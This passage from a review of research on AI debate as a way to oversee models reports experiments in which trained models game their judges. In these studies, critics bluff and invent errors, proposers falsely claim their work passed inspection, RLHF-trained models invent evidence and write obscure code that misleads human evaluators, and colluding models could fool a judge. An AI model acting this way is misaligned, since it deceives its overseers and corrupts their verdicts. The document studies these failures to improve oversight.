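Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, and 7 of those came from letting the judge compare both sides. Training against an opponent and replying to one could have added at most the remaining 2 points. Debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points on the hard questions and 0.3 on the easy ones.

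Letting debaters reply to each other seems to have improved judge accuracy little or not at all. The team trained separate models for debates in which each debater gave only one speech and could not answer the other, and judges were as accurate as they were with two speeches. The debaters may have been poor at refuting each other, or the judge may have ignored good refutations. Khan and colleagues also found little benefit from extra rounds with model judges.

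Training against an opponent seems to have helped. When each side gives only one speech, a debate looks the same to the judge as a double consultancy, so the two differ only in how the models were trained. The judge was equally accurate with the starting versions of both models. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint. The difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint.

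Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes persuasive tricks less effective. A confident claim with no evidence may satisfy a judge who hears nothing else, but it looks weak next to a speech with good quotations. The debater can learn this without reading its opponent's speech, because it gets lower rewards when it makes unsupported claims.

This part of the result is less certain than the overall rise in accuracy. The same team's earlier *NYU Debate Training Update* compared one-speech debates with double consultancy using two larger open models, and found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.38). Accuracy also rose with the models' skill at almost the same rate in both formats. That comparison was a weaker test of training, because the team varied skill mostly by changing the underlying model, the speeches it imitated and the number of samples in best-of-N. Still,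 the evidence that an opponent improves training comes from later experiments with one small model.

### More quotations from debaters, more repetition from consultants

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting version did. The extra quotation is a plausible reason for the rise in accuracy, and it fits with Anthropic's result, where accuracy stayed flat and the amount of quotation did not change. But neither team controlled how much the debaters quoted, so the link is only a correlation.

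The fully trained consultant quoted 70% fewer words than its starting version, although results varied so much that this trend was barely significant. Although it was instructed to find new material, 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Without an opponent's speeches for comparison, the judge apparently did not penalise this repetition enough to discourage it.

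To test whether the models had learned to persuade in general or only to persuade one judge, the team had GPT-4o, which they had not trained to judge, assess the same checkpoints. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that part of what the consultants learned was judge hacking.

Both figures need some caution. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo come from the same developer and may share weaknesses, so a trick that fools both would still produce a high correlation. An untrained judge may also agree with most consultants whatever they write. Their win rates would then vary little, which could lower the correlation even if the consultants had learned nothing specific to the trained judge.

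### Why accuracy with consultants stayed flat

Unlike Khan's team, Arnesen and colleagues saw no fall in judge accuracy as their consultant became more persuasive. Its win rate rose from 36% to about 50% during training, but the judge was no more accurate at the end than at the beginning.

In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, team member Julian Michael attributed the earlier decline partly to a judge that was "way too exploitable". That judge agreed with the strongest consultants so often that its accuracy could not exceed about 60%. The calibrated judge was much harder to persuade. As the consultants' win rate rose from 36% to 50% during training, the judge's maximum possible accuracy rose from 86% to 100%, and it stayed well above the actual accuracy of about 68%.

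If accuracy was 68% throughout, the win rates imply that the consultant at first convinced the judge about 54% of the time when it was right and 18% when it was wrong. By the end, those figures had risen to 68% and 32%. Training made the consultant 14 points more convincing in both cases, so the effects on accuracy cancelled out.

Some of this improvement may have had little to do with deception, because training may have done little more than overcome the judge's bias against the starting version of Llama. A calibrated judge should side with consultants about half the time when half of them are wrong, but this one was unusually unlikely to side with Llama at first. It had learned from transcripts of people and GPT-4-Turbo, and Arnesen and colleagues suspect that Llama's speeches were weaker than the speeches in those transcripts, or simply unfamiliar.

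The flat trend is therefore poor evidence that training a consultant is harmless. The experiment ended at about the point where the judge's approval became neutral, and further training could have pushed the win rate towards the range where Khan's judges did badly. The two experiments also used different models and different ways of making them persuasive, so the judge's calibration may not explain the whole difference in their results.

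An audience member asked Michael whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate. He replied that the other debater has to point out the manipulation. But in his team's experiments, letting the debaters answer each other did not measurably help the judge.

Michael also said the experiments had shown only that a supervisor can become more accurate, whereas the goal is to train more accurate models. Kenton and colleagues later tested this in mathematics by training a proposer that chooses its own answers.

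## Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge in mathematics

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to defend assigned answers, so training could change how well the debaters argued but not which answers they gave. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which the model chose its own answers and the judge could see the whole problem. They tested whether a model learns to solve more problems when a critic attacks its work than when it only has to satisfy the judge.

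### A proposer, a critic and a fixed judge

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The team knew the final answer to each problem but used these answers only to measure progress, not in debate training. They trained on half the problems and tested on the other half.

A single model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team did not train. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

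Each debate had three steps:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct. The team runs the judge eight times, and the proposer's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic receives 1 − r.

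If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The judge's instructions tell it to ignore persuasive language and warn that the critic will look for flaws even in a correct solution.

To train either role, the team held the earlier part of a debate fixed, sampled several versions of the next speech, continued the debate from each one to a verdict, and reinforced the versions that received higher reward. They split each training batch evenly between the proposer and the critic.

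The baseline is a trained version of open consultancy. The proposer chooses its answer, and the judge rewards its solution without hearing a critic. A consultant with an assigned answer can improve only by arguing better, but the proposer can increase its reward either by solving more problems or by making wrong solutions look right. The experiment measures which of these it learns.

The team also trained a proposer directly on the true answers, to estimate the best result that a perfect judge could produce.

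### Measuring the judge

To track the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect solutions the judge approves, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

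Suppose the proposer writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct. The judge approves 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. The proposer then learns to make its wrong solutions more convincing, and the judge now approves 69 correct ones and 25 wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 75% to 94%, but the judge's accuracy falls from 85% to 74% and the coefficient falls to 0.29.

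The team treats a falling coefficient as the sign of judge hacking. The coefficient also falls if the judge becomes too harsh, so it can detect when either the proposer or the critic misleads the judge.

### Results with and without a critic

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while its coefficient steadily fell, and the proposer's accuracy soon peaked and then declined. With a critic, approval rose less, the coefficient held steady for much longer, and accuracy rose until about 40% of the way through training and then stayed level.

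| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training on true answers beat training on the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points, and adding a critic gained 2.11 of those points:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is imprecise because both differences are small. If debate's real peak were at the lower end of its interval, the percentage would be only 23%. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the comparison by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for true answers comes from a single run, compared with three for the baseline and four for debate.

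The lasting difference in accuracy matters more in practice than the 2-point difference between the peaks, because the team used the true answers to find each peak. A developer without them would not know when to stop, and training for too long against the judge alone would have produced a worse model.

Debate preserved the judge's performance but did not raise it, whereas judges in the reading experiments became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The judge's task in the mathematics experiment may have become harder, though, because the proposer's remaining mistakes were probably less obvious as it improved. The judge still caught them about as reliably as before.

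Slower training may explain part of the delay in hacking. The team cut the learning rate (the size of each update to the model) to a quarter to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A baseline trained just as slowly would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

The team also checked whether the proposer and critic were both still improving. This is hard to tell from self-play, because a gain for one can hide a gain for the other, so they matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither consistently gained on the other, and the team saw no clear sign of the cycling that theorists had warned about.

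### What the judge accepted without a critic

Late in the baseline runs, the proposer relied on unjustified shortcuts, an authoritative tone and false assurances that its work had already passed inspection. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem that Kenton and colleagues print, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. During the day, the boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The solver must count the possible orders in which the secretary will type whatever letters remain.

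The proposer argued that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and the judge accepted this answer. But the proposer had assumed the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch. If letters 2 and 5 are left, the order could be 9-5-2, 5-9-2 or 5-2-9, or just 5-2 if the secretary typed letter 9 in the morning. When k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible pile gives the correct total of 704. A critic could have exposed the mistake in one sentence by pointing out the order 5-9-2.

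Two changes to the baseline failed to prevent hacking. In one, the judge compared two of the proposer's solutions and picked the better one, and the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. Comparing both sides had helped the judge in the reading debates of Arnesen and colleagues, where one of the two answers was always right, but two solutions from the same proposer can both be wrong and share the same trick. The other change made the proposer write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking in the end.

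In preliminary tests, an untrained critic was no better than no critic. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Here the judge and the untrained model solved the problems about equally well, so the critic may have had to become useful during training.

Learning to convince the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. When the team trained on true answers, the proposer earned much more reward on the training problems than on the test problems. When the judge provided the reward, the difference was much smaller. Using only a fifth of the training problems strengthened this contrast and sped up hacking. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. The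 same may have happened in the earlier experiments on evolving prompts for Qwen models, where strategies selected for persuasion generalised better than those selected for truth. Good generalisation may partly mean that a model has found a weakness the judge shows on all kinds of problems.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In the successful debates, the critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. Its private reasoning could be longer. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques became much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer critiques. In a post about the research, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

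If the critic always persuades the judge to reject the proposer's solution, the proposer has nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of different solutions to the same problem, and in this case a correct solution earns no more than an incorrect one.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players. The order of the speeches favours the critic, which can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, both sides had the same word limit and chance to reply.

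A short word limit can also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error, even when the explanation would help the judge. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. All the limits gave similar training dynamics and peak accuracy, so the result did not depend on an exact length.

A developer without an answer key would find it harder to set the limit. The developer could still notice a critic that won nearly every debate, but a critic that misled the judge only on the hardest problems would be much harder to spot, because its record might look like that of a good critic facing a weak proposer.

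Word limits did not make the critic honest. The team usually instructed it to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training, but rarely by the end. It learned the same behaviour when the team instead instructed it to give the strongest evidence against every solution, so the reward had overridden the instructions. Some of its criticisms correctly identified steps the proposer had skipped. Others quibbled about the problem's wording and seldom won a majority of the judge's eight verdicts.

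Kenton and colleagues regard a dishonest critic as acceptable in principle. A developer would discard it after training and deploy only the proposer, so only the correctness of the proposer's solutions matters. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the best case for a client, guilty or not. But they admit that their critic fell short of this ideal, because it made many crude attempts to pressure the judge as well as raising real objections.

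### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge faster than the original one. A critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. Accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one, and highest when the proposer could also answer.

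With the extra turn, the proposer trained by the weakened judge came close to the accuracy that debate achieved with the full-strength judge. The weakened judge's coefficient was lower throughout but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the coefficient declines may matter more for the proposer's accuracy than its level, although a low level slows learning. With the full-strength judge, an extra turn made no difference because one critique was enough to keep the judge reliable.

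This is better evidence for rebuttal than the reading experiments provided, but the speeches were not encouraging. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by making false claims about what the proposer had written, and the proposer's replies became more emphatic and accusatory. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it was shown the reply, perhaps because the reply made it less likely to accept a bluff.

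### Training a proposer that has instructions to be wrong

In another test, the team instructed the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than an ordinary proposer's, but training raised it to a similar peak. By then it was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems. This happened with and without a critic, so the judge's reward was enough to override the instruction. The critic again kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the proposer's peak accuracy.

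With the weakened judge, the team also instructed the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. This critic kept inventing errors despite training and made the judge less reliable, but the proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debates with that judge.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The intention to mislead came from a prompt and conflicted with the easiest way to earn reward. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct. The test also assumes that the two players compete. The team notes that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and that debate training relies on starting with models that do not collude.

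### Convincing the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training. To find out whether the critic could do better, the team trained it separately on a fixed set of solutions, this time using the true answers. It learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying each one correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

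The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict. Either possibility is a problem for the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because a critic may recognize that a solution is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge.

The rules of the experiment may have made persuasion harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still lead to a correct answer. So even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might have had to work out the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which comes from having the judge check one small step instead of the whole problem.

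### A similar experiment in which the critic misled the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of Lennie Wells and others, who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics in 2026. Wells's proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and others |
|---|---|---|
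| Proposer and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination | Harder levels of MATH, an older set of competition problems |
| Starting skill | Slightly below the judge's 66.7% | Close to the maximum, before the team shortened the model's reasoning |
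| Maximum length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 570 words |

Wells's team tested two-turn and four-turn debates in which the critic always spoke last. With Llama as judge, the proposer's final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. In the four-turn debates, however, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. The same tendency developed more slowly with the stronger Qwen judge.

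A proposer can keep improving even as the judge gets worse. Suppose 60% of its solutions are correct, and the critic is so effective that the judge approves only 10% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right just 46% of the time, yet a correct solution is ten times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. Reinforcement learning can use that difference. If the judge stops approving any solutions, the difference disappears, which could explain why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

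Kenton and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to how skilled the models were before training. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells's team restricted its reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic finds few real errors, so it can win more often only by misleading the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer made more mistakes, and the proposer and critic both had more to learn about mathematics.

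The length of the critiques may be just as important. Wells's critic, which could write several times as much as DeepMind's, learned to win by misleading the judge, and DeepMind's critic did much the same when it had no length limit. Wells's team did not test tighter limits. The critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment, so speaking last cannot be the whole explanation.

Neither comparison isolates a single cause, since the models, problems and rules all changed together. Wells's team also trained each setup only once, with one random seed, and had refined its prompts more for debate than for the baseline.

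### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Better rules might prevent the critic from winning with unfounded attacks. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator must state how likely each part of the prover's argument is to be true, and it loses reward when its estimates are wrong. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play this game on the QuALITY reading questions.

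Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was right. When the debate had narrowed to a claim that seemed simple enough, a larger commercial model judged that claim in place of a human. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every round to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth round to increase its reward.

Neither player clearly learned anything. In runs of up to 100 rounds with a 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's errors fluctuated without steadily declining, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed from its starting model. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no clear learning either.

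A debate transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows some of the difficulties. The prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, so settling one of them gave little information about the original answer. The estimator could read the story but kept giving probabilities near 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that the cause is structural, because ordinary training may be unable to find a strategy that is optimal in theory. Their experiment is too limited to establish this. The prover hardly changed, so they could not observe how a skilled prover would behave, and they list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts among the limitations. The result confirms that a proof of good incentives is not enough to make training work, but it provides almost no evidence about whether prover-estimator debate would prevent obfuscation among capable models.

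### Judge strength when there is no opponent

Wang compared 12 combinations of proposer and judge on school arithmetic, all without a critic. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training later accepted fewer wrong answers, and within each family of models the larger judge was fooled less. The evidence on how quickly judges were fooled was less clear. In one planned comparison, a judge with 3 billion parameters was fooled about 3.5 times sooner than one with 7 billion, even though the smaller judge had the larger advantage in ability over its proposer. This suggests that the judge's own ability may matter more than its lead over the proposer, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two effects.

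To test whether the judges had kept accuracy from improving, Wang replaced them with true answers. The larger proposer then improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had prevented progress for that model. The smaller proposer showed no clear improvement even with true answers.

Larger judges also delayed hacking in open-ended tasks such as writing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained proposers against judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, every proposer eventually earned high scores from its judge and low ones from gpt-oss-120b. With a larger judge, this happened later, and the score from gpt-oss-120b reached a higher peak before it fell.

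Proposers trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, so reasoning seemed to solve the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that one of these proposers had learned to deceive the larger model too. Future debate experiments could run into the same problem, because Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model in place of true answers when they extend debate to tasks that have none, and such a model could score successful hacking as real improvement.

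The speed of hacking also depends on how easily the proposer comes across a weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted several kinds of worthless answer in a model's training data, then trained the model on mathematics against various judges. They multiplied how often the model gave each kind of answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where hacking occurred, the model first learned to exploit the kind with the highest product. A critic might therefore slow hacking by making the judge less likely to accept such answers, though Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

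In their experiments, hacking occurred only on hard problems. When a model rarely finds the right answer, its only rewarded attempt may be a worthless answer that the judge accepts, and training then strongly reinforces that answer. This is a concern for scalable oversight because developers need it most on hard problems.

How a judge reaches its verdict can matter more than its size. Zhou found that a judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when instructed to recompute the solution, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposer's. That judge could solve about 93% of the problems the proposer got wrong. The DeepMind judge could solve only two thirds of its problems, and under the same rule it would reject correct solutions whenever its own answer was wrong.

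## What happens when the judges are people

Radhakrishnan, Arnesen, Kenton, Wells and their colleagues did not test their trained models on people. Carro and colleagues mention no such test in their October 2026 review of the research. The main experiments with human judges used either human debaters or models that had not been trained to win. It is therefore unknown whether reinforcement learning would make debaters more helpful to people or more misleading.

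The closest evidence comes from studies that make a model more persuasive and measure how people's judgements change. Other studies compare debate with consultancy while keeping the debaters the same, so they can show which format helps people more at one level of debater skill, but not what happens as that skill rises.

### Stronger and weaker debaters

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21 who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. They chose these judges without looking at the correct answers. The judges read the same best-of-16 speeches from GPT-4-Turbo as the model judges had, and gave 953 verdicts on 47 of the story questions.

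Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo as judge was right 76% of the time in debate and 54% in consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, though on a separate set of 24 questions.

Consultancy did much less harm to human judges' accuracy than to the model judge's. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Believing a consultant who had no plausible evidence played a part in only 14%. A dishonest consultant could quote real passages that seemed to support its answer and leave out the one that refuted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding some or none existed.

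Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not make the judges more accurate. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

The judges also stated how confident they were, from 5% to 95%. In debate they were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. The judges' stated confidence helped identify reliable verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict below 75% confidence in debates without questions from the judge, they kept 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Debate beat consultancy at every threshold they tried. Combining several people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%.

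The team tested whether persuasiveness mattered by giving the human judges two weaker debaters, GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16 and Claude 2.1 at best-of-4. With model judges, these had Elo ratings of −60 and 79, compared with 141 for the main debater. People were less accurate with either of them than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy in debates without questions ranged from 86% to 92%.

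This agrees with the trend for model judges, but it is much weaker evidence. The weaker debaters argued about 32 different questions, and they were less capable models overall, so they may have understood the stories less well. People also judged about equally well with the two weaker debaters, whose Elo ratings were 139 points apart. Their accuracy changed between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, which were only 62 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. If so, an Elo rating from model judges is a poor guide to how well a debater persuades people.

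Selecting speeches for persuasiveness had no visible effect of its own either. The GPT-4 experiments ranged from no selection to best-of-16 selection, and their results all fell within the same 6-point range. The team changed prompts, word limits and questions between experiments, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The human results support the claim that more capable models make better debaters, but they provide little evidence about the effect of optimisation pressure.

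### A single model trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did use reinforcement learning (from human feedback, or RLHF), but they trained a model with no opponent, a setup that resembles open consultancy. One task used the QuALITY questions, but here the human evaluators could consult the passage for up to three minutes. The other used hard programming problems, and evaluators had ten minutes to inspect and test each program.

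Asking people for every reward would have cost too much, so the team used automated rewards instead. For the reading task, one reward model imitated the verdicts of Khan's judges, and another imitated the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. People then assessed the answers the models gave to 250 questions per task before and after training.

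Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on story questions | +6.0 | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

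The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on tests instead. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests, while the untrained model's program, which was easier to find fault with, passed 58.3% of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

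In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since argued that much of this result may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

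In the reading task, the reward model scored arguments without seeing the story. The training code also cut the stories so short that around 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its arguments more convincing. The experiment may still fairly represent how a model that lacks the information to answer learns to please a judge who also lacks it, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people.

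### Chatbots selected to change political opinions

The largest experiments on persuasion have no opposing debater and no correct answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group.

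To make the chatbots more persuasive, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener's opinion. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the participant the one with the highest predicted effect.

The selection increased the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The team also estimated that chatbots would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, if every choice of model, prompt and method favoured persuasion. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16.0% inaccurate.

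Persuasiveness rose with the number of claims, and the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce a larger share of errors. But the errors do not seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. When the team told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive.

Critics of debate would expect some loss of accuracy under pressure to persuade, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the chatbot's statements, not of the listener's verdict. Judge accuracy concerns the verdict, which can't be checked on a question such as whether a tax should rise, because there is no answer key. Accurate statements can also be used to defend a false answer, as in the spaceship debate, where both debaters quoted the story accurately. A listener can equally reach a true conclusion after hearing some false claims. The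 chatbots also had nobody to contradict them, so the experiment is informative about consultancy at most.

It matters how strong this kind of unopposed persuasion has become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared several leading models with 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved listeners' opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

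Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed but did not close the gap. The models normally replied within a second, in about 294 words. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a human typist, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

This is a reason to enforce word limits in debate. Like the model judges, people appear to favor long speeches, at least when nobody answers the speaker. Word limits would remove most of the advantage the AI had in these conversations, though a model could still learn another way to win.

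Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion. An opponent might help by pointing out inaccurate claims, but these conversations had none, so they don't show whether listeners would have believed the corrections.

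Most of the change in opinion was temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a debate judge gives a verdict right after reading the debate, when the effect of persuasion is strongest.

### Debaters of fixed skill

Experiments that don't train the debaters show more clearly how an opponent affects a human judge. In the earliest of these, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and others tested one- and two-turn debates on the QuALITY questions. According to Carro and colleagues, they found that the debates did not make people more accurate.

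Michael and colleagues obtained the first positive result in 2023, with people as both debaters and judges in the hidden-text setting. Judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, and the debates were about two thirds as long as the consultancies.

The same team also ran GPT-4 as debater and consultant. The human debaters, who were more skilled, made human judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy than GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues later found the same contrast with model judges. But replacing a model with a person changes much more than persuasiveness, and the comparison has only two levels of skill. When the debaters were GPT-4, Michael's team found no benefit from debate.

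#### Judges with strong beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studies judges who already have opinions on the subject, unlike judges of debates about a story they have never read. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued one side or both, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions over three rounds.

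Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Judges with mainstream views did much better with debate, finishing at 71.1%, compared with about 56% in consultancy. Sceptics improved in both formats, to 69.0% in debate and 64.3% in consultancy, but the difference between formats was not statistically significant.

The published breakdown shows that people sided with the consultant in 84% of the 218 sessions where it was right and 63% of the 230 where it was wrong. Its overall win rate was therefore 73%, which limited judge accuracy to at most 77%. People fell well short of that limit because the consultant also won most of the sessions where it was wrong.

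Judges with mainstream views were easier to talk out of a correct answer than sceptics. When a consultant argued against their correct first answer, they kept it in 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. In debate, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancy.

People's confidence was also more accurate after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so people's stated confidence was worse than that after hearing a consultant and only slightly better after a debate. Rahman and colleagues found judges overconfident in both formats, most of all when they were more than 80% sure, which is less reassuring than Khan's result that judges in debate were too cautious.

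#### Judges without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on claims about science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The judges were limited by how little they knew about the subjects, not by having a story withheld from them. This is closer to the position of someone supervising a more knowledgeable system. The debaters also had no tool for verifying quotations.

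One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater with the true answer argued that the United States had banned them, and cited Concorde as proof that such aircraft existed. Its opponent said that no reliable supersonic airliner had been built, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between two confident accounts.

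Each person chose an answer, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (92 people, p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy (80 people). The headline figure of 507 people covers five versions of the experiment.

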